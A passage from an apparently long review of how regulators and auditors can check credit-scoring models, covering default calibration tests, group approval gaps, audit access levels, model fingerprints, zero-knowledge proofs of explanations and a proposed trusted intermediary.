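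The regulator's alternative is to allow only simple models that she can read in full. Let f_L be the lender's preferred model, f_R the regulator's, and x_S the few inputs that she can follow. If both sides measure success by squared error and simply want different scores for the same people, a complex model with a limited description serves the regulator better when

min over β of E[ (f_L(x) − f_R(x) − β·x_S)² ] < min over β of E[ (f_R(x) − β·x_S)² ]

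E is the average over applicants, and β represents the weights in the best linear summary. The left side is the part of their disagreement that the summary misses, and the right side is the part of the regulator's ideal model that a simple model would miss. A ban on complex models therefore makes sense only when the disagreement is large or hard to summarise, or when a simple model would miss little of that ideal model.

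Most explanation tools report the inputs that best summarise a model's overall behaviour. Blattner and colleagues show that the regulator should instead ask about the inputs that best predict where she and the lender disagree. If she is worried about unequal approval rates, these are the inputs that best predict which group an applicant belongs to, even if they have little to do with repayment.

They tested this on about 300,000 credit files, each with 518 variables, from people who opened a credit card in 2012. The lender approved anyone with a probability of default of 15% or less, and the regulator wanted scores to be more equal between minority and other applicants. The table shows results for applicants who were not in the training data.

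| What the regulator allows | Gap in approval rates | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Any model, with no limits | 4.5 points | 0.0934 |
| Only a linear model with five inputs | 1.8 points | 0.1103 |
| Any model, with limits on the five inputs that best summarise repayment | 0.9 points | 0.1025 |
| Any model, with limits on the five inputs that best predict minority status | Almost zero | 0.1031 |

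The targeted description nearly closed the gap but raised squared error by about 10% compared with the unrestricted model. Allowing only the simple model raised the error by 18% and left a larger gap. The comparison probably exaggerates how much accuracy is lost by using a simple model, because a linear model with five inputs is much cruder than the additive models that matched boosted trees on other loan data.

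Besides reading the disclosure, the regulator in this study knows how borrowers repay and what she is worried about, and she sets the values that the description must show. Few supervisors are in that position. The theory also assumes that the lender calculates the description truthfully from the model it really uses. A regulator can therefore use the theory to decide what to ask, but not to check whether the answer is true.

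Regulators could instead wait for results and fine lenders whose borrowers default too often. Blattner and colleagues think that this would help but be slow, and that a regulator looking only at outcomes couldn't easily tell a bad model from bad luck. They recommend combining fines with checks on the description before the lender uses the model.

### Records, liability and honest mistakes

Defenders of explanations can reply that a written reason commits the operator to a claim that someone may later contradict. This happened when Dun & Bradstreet's account of a score did not fit the refusal it was meant to explain. A specific reason is much easier to disprove than a vague one such as "too much debt". Bauer and colleagues describe a 2025 judgment in which a regional court in Bayreuth, Germany, ordered a credit bureau to disclose how much weight each item of data had carried, and what the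 score would have been without it. Anyone with access to the model can recalculate that score and show if the bureau's figure is wrong.

Bauer and colleagues point out that if an independent report contradicted a lender's own explanation, applicants could use the discrepancy to claim damages or trigger fines under EU data protection law. This risk, like the US ban on inaccurate reasons in adverse action notices, gives a lender good reason to be truthful, but only if it expects someone to check its explanations.

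Black and colleagues' interviews suggest that checking matters a great deal. Everyone they interviewed at a lender subject to fair-lending law said the lender had a dedicated compliance unit, and the researchers identify supervisors' examinations as the main reason for that work. Staff may describe their own programmes generously, and the interviews took place before the current US administration began to dismantle much of the oversight system, which did not cover companies that only sell credit scores. Some of the legal pressure remains. Black and colleagues note that the CFPB's removal of the effects test from Regulation B does not settle whether the Equal Credit Opportunity Act itself prohibits unintended discriminatory effects, and courts have consistently found that it does.

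Bordt and colleagues accept that people have more reason to be truthful when they expect to keep dealing with each other. A bank may never hear from a refused applicant again, but it will meet its supervisor every year, and being caught in one false explanation could damage its credibility for a long time. Their argument therefore applies more strongly to explanations for applicants than to those for supervisors. However, Bauer and colleagues warn that banks also have an incentive to play down a model's weaknesses to supervisors.

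Most wrong explanations may be mistakes rather than deceptions, though none of these studies measured how often either happens. Bauer and colleagues note that sampling problems and other technical faults can distort an explanation without anyone noticing. Explanations can help an honest operator find its own errors, and Bordt and colleagues still recommend them for debugging. But an honest operator can still be wrong about its model. For example, a lender could accidentally run its explanation program on an old version of the model and send applicants the wrong reasons, and the wording of the notices wouldn't reveal the mistake.

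## What evidence would show that the model in use is the model described?

To show that it uses the model it describes, an operator needs repayment records, comparisons between groups, and records that let an auditor rerun past decisions. Many of these checks require access to a model that the operator or its vendor wants to keep secret. Cryptographic proofs and independent intermediaries might solve this problem, but the proofs are still prototypes and the intermediaries are only a proposal.

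| Operator's claim | Evidence that tests it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| These inputs drove this decision | A rerun with inputs changed, and an explanation that the auditor recomputes | Other accurate explanations may exist |
| The model uses no forbidden inputs or stand-ins | Approvals and errors compared across groups, and matched test applications | The auditor has to know which groups and inputs to test |
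| The model performs as documented | Predicted against actual defaults, and an independent benchmark model | Results take months, and refused applicants have none |
| The model in use is the one examined | The model file's fingerprint, and reruns of past decisions | Neither shows that the model is any good |

### Predicted and actual defaults

An outcome test sorts borrowers by their PD, waits until the period that the PD covers has passed, and counts the defaults. Suppose a lender that refuses anyone with a PD above 8% checks 3,500 loans after twelve months:

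| PD | Loans | Expected defaults | Range consistent with chance | Actual defaults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2,000 | 40 | 28 to 52 | 25 |
| 5% | 1,000 | 50 | 37 to 63 | 50 |
| 7% | 500 | 35 | 24 to 46 | 50 |

For n loans with a PD of p, the range is n × p ± 1.96 × √(n × p × (1 − p)), which should contain the actual number of defaults 95% of the time if the PD is right. The model predicted 125 defaults in total and 125 borrowers defaulted, so checking only the total would not reveal that the model overstates the risk of the safest borrowers and understates that of the riskiest. If each repaid loan earns $400 and each default costs $4,600, the lender expected to make $25,000 on the group with a 7% PD but lost $50,000.

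The range assumes that borrowers default independently. In a recession many default together, so a validator who finds 50 defaults in a bad year should look at other years before concluding that the model is wrong. The test also covers only people who got loans. To find out whether applicants refused at 22% would have repaid, the lender could approve a small random sample of such applicants, or check how those it refused repaid other lenders.

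Tiwari's CredWise prototype shows that a model's explanations can stay stable while its PDs are far from actual default rates. He trained boosted trees on Lending Club loans from 2007 to 2016 and tested them on 56,311 loans from 2018. The raw PDs differed from actual default rates by an average of 29 percentage points, probably in large part because the training gave defaults extra weight, which pushed PDs up. An adjustment that used no 2018 outcomes cut the average gap to about 6 points. Yet the SHAP rankings of the inputs for 2017 and 2018 were almost identical, with a correlation of 0.996, so a validator who looked only at the rankings would not have detected the error in the raw PDs.

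### Group comparisons and matched applications

Comparing approval rates between groups takes more cases than an auditor might expect. In *ZK-SR117*, Uddin, Orpita and colleagues (2026) applied a simple credit-approval model to 102,477 US mortgage applications and found a gap of 6.5 percentage points between the approval rates of white and nonwhite applicants. When they repeatedly sampled 8,192 of those applications, 95% of the estimated gaps lay between 3.9 and 9.1 points, and with samples of 32,768 the range narrowed to between 5.5 and 7.7. If a supervisor allowed a gap of up to 5 points, a sample of 8,192 could not reliably show that this model exceeded the limit.

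A difference in a model's errors between groups is better evidence that it uses a stand-in than a gap in approvals, which may only reflect differences in income or debts. Suppose the model gives 1,000 borrowers from each of two groups a PD of 5%, and 50 from group A default but only 30 from group B. The model overstates group B's risk, so the lender is probably refusing some people in that group whom it would approve if their PDs were accurate.

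Auditors can also submit pairs of made-up applications that match except in one respect. If the model never receives an applicant's ethnicity, the auditor has to change details that tend to go with it instead. In the earlier example of 20 inputs about shopping and phone use, switching one answer raises a PD from 8% to about 10%. Switching four answers, the average difference between the two ethnic groups, raises it to 19%. An auditor who changes one input at a time could therefore miss a serious problem.

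Matched tests can cover people as well as models. If two testers with the same finances visit a branch and a loan officer encourages only one of them to apply, no test of the scoring model would reveal the difference in treatment.

### An independent benchmark model

A validator can train her own model and compare its PDs with the operator's. Suppose the two agree closely for most applicants, but her model gives self-employed people an average PD of 12% and the operator's gives them 6%. She can then start by checking the repayment records of self-employed borrowers, since the disagreement alone doesn't show which model is wrong.

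Two models trained on the same data can share a fault. If a field recording calls from the collections department has leaked into the data, both models will use it and their estimated probabilities of default will agree. The validator should therefore choose the inputs herself and, if she can, use data from another source.

### What each level of access allows

How much of this an auditor can do depends on what the operator lets her see. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, distinguish several levels of access. For a credit model, they would work roughly like this:

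| Access | What the auditor can do | What she can establish |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Submit applications and see the scores | Whether changing an input changes the score, and whether past scores come out the same |
| Grey-box | Also see some internal values, such as each tree's result | Which parts of the model raised a score |
| De facto white-box | Run any analysis on the model without copying it | Exact attributions, and every point at which the model splits on postcode |
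| White-box | Hold the model file | The same, with her own software and her own fingerprint of the file |
| Outside-the-box | Read training data, code, documents and internal test results | Whether an input leaked, how the lender selected its data, and what its own tests found |

Casper and colleagues argue that black-box access is too weak for a rigorous audit. An auditor can try only a tiny share of the possible inputs, and her results depend on which ones she picks. Developers who know the test cases can also change the model's outputs on them without fixing the underlying fault.

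Their evidence comes largely from neural networks, and some of the techniques they recommend, such as using gradients to search for failures, don't work on boosted trees. The case for access to documents and data still applies fully to credit. An auditor can learn by submitting applications that a field such as "contact code 7" has a large effect on scores, but she needs the documentation to learn when the lender fills it in.

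*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit, because it gives concrete evidence about the particular system and carries less risk than stronger access. This is compatible with Casper and colleagues' argument for going beyond that minimum. The paper also claims that query results are guaranteed to be faithful to how the system would behave in practice, but this holds only if the auditor's queries reach the system that scores real applicants. An operator could send them to a different copy, deliberately or by accident. The auditor can guard against this by including applications that the lender has already decided and checking that the new scores match the original ones.

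### One refusal, traced back to the model

The hypothetical applicant with a PD of 22% applied in March to a lender that refuses anyone above 15%. In August, she disputes the reasons in her refusal notice. If the lender kept her inputs, the model file, the score, the cut-off and the settings of the explanation method, an auditor can trace the refusal.

The record should also contain the model's fingerprint, a short string that a standard program calculates from the file. Changing a single digit in the file changes the string, and nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same one. The auditor then takes these steps:

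1. Compare the fingerprint in the decision record with the one that the validator noted when she approved the model.
2. Calculate the fingerprint of the stored file to confirm that it is the same model.
3. Run the stored application through the model, which should give a PD of 22%.
4. Recompute the explanation with the recorded reference applicant. It should attribute 7 points to card use, 9 to the missed payment and 1 to the short history.
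5. Compare these reasons with the notice, and the stored inputs with the credit bureau's records.

Each step can expose a different fault. If the fingerprints differ, the lender used a version that nobody approved. If the rerun gives 17%, something is missing from the record, perhaps the program that turned raw data into the model's inputs. If only the attributions differ, the lender may have run its explanation program on an old model. If everything matches but the bureau has no record of a missed payment, the lender has accurately explained a decision based on false data.

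A matching PD for one applicant is weak evidence of which version produced it, because another model could also give her 22%. The auditor should rerun several hundred decisions and compare the new PDs with the recorded ones to several decimal places. A retrained model might make the same decision for 99% of applicants, but it will seldom give them exactly the same PDs. The auditor should allow for tiny differences, because standard boosted-tree software can give slightly different results on different hardware, as Melissaris, Polychroniadou and colleagues note in *ZKBoost* (2026).

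A lender in a dispute could also rewrite its own records. It can rule this out by giving each day's fingerprints to an outside party, so that anyone can later check whether a file has changed. This costs very little and reveals nothing useful about the model.

The EU's AI Act will require part of this trail. Under Article 12, high-risk systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, and Articles 19 and 26 require suppliers and users to keep the logs under their control for at least six months. For credit scoring, these duties start in December 2027. Article 12 sets minimum log contents for remote biometric identification systems but not for credit scoring, so it does not expressly require a lender to store every input or a fingerprint. Six months is too short to test a twelve-month PD against outcomes, but financial firms may have to keep the logs longer because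 they must keep them with the records they hold under financial services law. In the US, Regulation B requires lenders to keep consumer applications and the information used to evaluate them for 25 months, but it doesn't mention the model file.

### A model the bank cannot see

A bank that buys scores from a vendor can record what it sent and what came back, but it can't fingerprint or rerun a model that it doesn't hold. It can still compare the scores with later defaults, and SR 26-2 treats such monitoring as sound practice for vendor models too. It can also resend the same 500 test applications every month. A changed score would show that the vendor has changed something. If no score changes, the model is probably the same, but the bank still doesn't know whether the vendor's documentation describes it correctly.

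*A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) describes a stronger check. The vendor publishes a commitment, which is like a fingerprint of the model but is also guaranteed to reveal nothing about it. The vendor can later show a regulator the committed model. It can also prove to customers who see only the scores that each score came from that model.

### Proving a calculation without revealing the model

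The second option uses a zero-knowledge proof, a way to convince someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. *Engineering Trustworthy Machine-Learning Operations with Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2025) illustrates this with software that decides whether a citizen's income qualifies her for a benefit. She can prove that she qualifies while keeping her income secret.

For a credit score, the model is the secret. The procedure goes roughly as follows:

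1. The lender publishes a commitment to its model before it receives any applications.
2. An applicant's data arrive, and the lender calculates her PD.
3. Software rewrites the calculation as a long list of equations, one for each small step, such as multiplying an input by a weight.
4. The lender produces a proof that it knows a set of numbers that match the commitment, satisfy every equation and give a PD of 22%.
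5. The applicant or an auditor runs a short program that accepts or rejects the proof.

The last step is quick because the proof combines the equations into polynomials, so the program can check them together rather than one by one. It checks the polynomials at a point that the lender could not predict. Two different polynomials can agree at only a few points, so a false calculation has a negligible chance of passing.

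*ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) extended this to explanations, in response to Bordt and colleagues' argument that lenders can manipulate them. The lender commits to its model and either commits to LIME's settings or publishes them. For each decision, it proves that it generated altered versions of the application correctly, ran the committed model on them and fitted LIME's simple model to the results. The lender and the applicant each supply a random number for choosing the altered versions, so the lender can't pick a convenient set. To save time, the proof checks that the lender's fit is close enough to the best possible one instead of repeating the fitting.

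### What the proofs cost

These proofs take much longer to produce than to check, which suits a lender with a server and an applicant with a phone.

| Proof | Model | Time to produce | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| One LIME explanation (Yadav and colleagues) | Neural network with two layers of 16 units | Up to 1.5 minutes | Up to 0.12 seconds |
| Gap in approval rates across 32,768 applications (Uddin and colleagues) | Logistic regression with four inputs | About 2 minutes | Under 2 seconds |
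| Training on about 30,000 credit card accounts (Melissaris and colleagues) | 100 boosted trees, each five questions deep | 22 to 38 minutes | Both sides take part throughout |

If each proof takes 1.5 minutes, a lender could prove the explanations for 20,000 refusals in about 500 hours of computing time, which seems practical. But Yadav and colleagues tested very small models. Their network, with 23 inputs, has roughly 700 adjustable numbers, compared with about 6,200 in a modest credit network, and their random forests had only five or six trees. They used 300 altered cases per explanation, while an ordinary LIME run often uses thousands. A version of LIME that starts from the nearest case with the opposite decision took almost five minutes to prove.

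Whether a proof about a whole portfolio is useful also depends on how it is designed. Uddin and colleagues first tried to add up all the results in a single proof, but the totals overflowed, which made the answers useless. They had to split the applications into 32 batches and combine the counts afterwards. Their software could not handle boosted trees, which rules out many of the models that lenders would most want to keep secret.

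Melissaris and colleagues cover boosted trees, but they prove only that the model was trained correctly, not that it produced a particular score or explanation. Their proof shows that every split in every tree is the best one for the committed data, without rebuilding the trees. Their software's accuracy was within 1% of the standard version's, but the proof for the credit card data required exchanging 61 gigabytes. The checker also has to take part, so the lender can't publish a proof for anyone to verify later.

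The lender can instead run the model on secure hardware, a protected part of a processor that certifies what it ran. Uddin and colleagues acknowledge that this is simpler and faster today, but the auditor then has to trust the chip's maker, and researchers have broken such protections before.

### What a valid proof leaves open

A zero-knowledge proof shows that someone performed a stated calculation with committed numbers. If the calculation was LIME with a badly chosen neighbourhood, the applicant gets a misleading explanation with a valid proof. If the lender's file contains a missed payment that never happened, the proof will still be valid.

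Yadav and colleagues also acknowledge that an operator can train a model to make biased decisions while giving innocuous explanations, which will pass verification because the operator did compute them from that model. They suggest that a proof of training would prevent this, and the work on boosted trees is a step in that direction. But a proof of training would still be valid if ordinary training produced stand-ins for ethnicity, or if a lender left inconvenient borrowers out of the data before committing to it.

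One record in Uddin and colleagues' mortgage data had a loan-to-value figure almost 3,000 standard deviations from the average, probably a leftover placeholder code. Once they capped extreme values and retrained the model, the gap in approval rates fell from 9.1 points to 6.5. A valid proof of the first figure would have confirmed the calculation but not caught the bad data. The data also record approvals, not repayments, so their proofs can't show whether a model predicts defaults.

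Their system ties a proof to one version of a model. When they retrained the model and checked the old version's proof against the new version's key, the software rejected the proof. But they have not yet built a separate commitment to the model's weights. The bank could also filter the pool of records before the auditor draws a random sample from it. They propose that banks commit to the whole pool when filing their regulatory reports, before anyone draws the sample. They designed the system around SR 11-7, which US regulators had already replaced by the time the paper appeared.

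Even with these gaps closed, a bank could prove good results for one model and use another to score applicants. To prevent this, every applicant's score would need its own proof tied to the same commitment.

A supervisor with the legal power to see a model can inspect and rerun it, so she needs such proofs less. They would be more useful to applicants and to banks that buy scores, because neither can expect to see the model.

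### An intermediary that holds the model

Another solution is to give the model to someone both sides trust. Bauer and colleagues propose an "XAI intermediary" that would hold lenders' models, training data and documentation, and disclose only what each reader needs. Applicants would get a report with attributions and counterfactuals for their own case. Supervisors would get a global report that includes the model's performance for different demographic groups.

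Bauer and colleagues see a weakness in the Court of Justice's ruling, which leaves disputes over trade secrets to courts and data protection authorities. Many of these bodies lack the technical expertise, and their procedures vary. In Germany, people bring these disputes to the civil courts, which can't examine a company's secrets without the other party seeing them. They say SCHUFA has responded by using only logistic regression and boosted trees, giving consumers simplified explanations in an app, and reserving the full details for data protection authorities.

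The intermediary could be a public agency with the power to demand information, or a business paid by lenders. A public agency would be more independent but could be slow and lack expertise. A business might be reluctant to upset the lenders paying it, so Bauer and colleagues suggest oversight, audit standards and regular changes of provider. Under the GDPR, the lender would still have to explain its decisions itself, so a paid service would add to its work.

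They don't estimate the cost, but their list of requirements suggests it would be high. The intermediary would need secure data centres with backup copies, specialised processors, records that nobody can alter, and separate websites for applicants and firms. It would also need data scientists and ethicists to review difficult cases. Small lenders would probably struggle to pay a share of this unless the state covered much of it.

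Under data protection law, the lender also needs a lawful basis for giving the intermediary its training data, which contain personal information about past borrowers. If the intermediary acts as the lender's data processor, it has to follow the lender's instructions and can't judge independently. If the two are jointly responsible for the data, both take on heavier duties. Storing many lenders' models and data in one place would attract hackers.

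An intermediary's explanations would have the same technical limits as anyone else's. The intermediary would still have to choose a reference group and deal with related inputs, although it could apply one published rule to every lender. More usefully, it could also run the stronger tests, including group comparisons, outcome tests and reruns of disputed decisions. To run them, it would need repayment records and proof that its copy was the model in use. A fingerprint attached to every score would provide that proof only if the intermediary also reran a sample of real decisions, because a lender could attach the right fingerprint to a score from the wrong model.

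According to Uddin and colleagues, oversight of bank models arguably fails mainly when a nominally independent validator signs off without real scrutiny. Cryptography can show that a separate person signed the report, but not that she examined the model.

De facto white-box access would avoid much of the expense and risk of a central store. The model would stay on the lender's computers, and an outside auditor could run any test on it without taking a copy. Because the lender would control those computers, the auditor would have to check the model's fingerprint at every visit and compare its scores with decisions that applicants had received.
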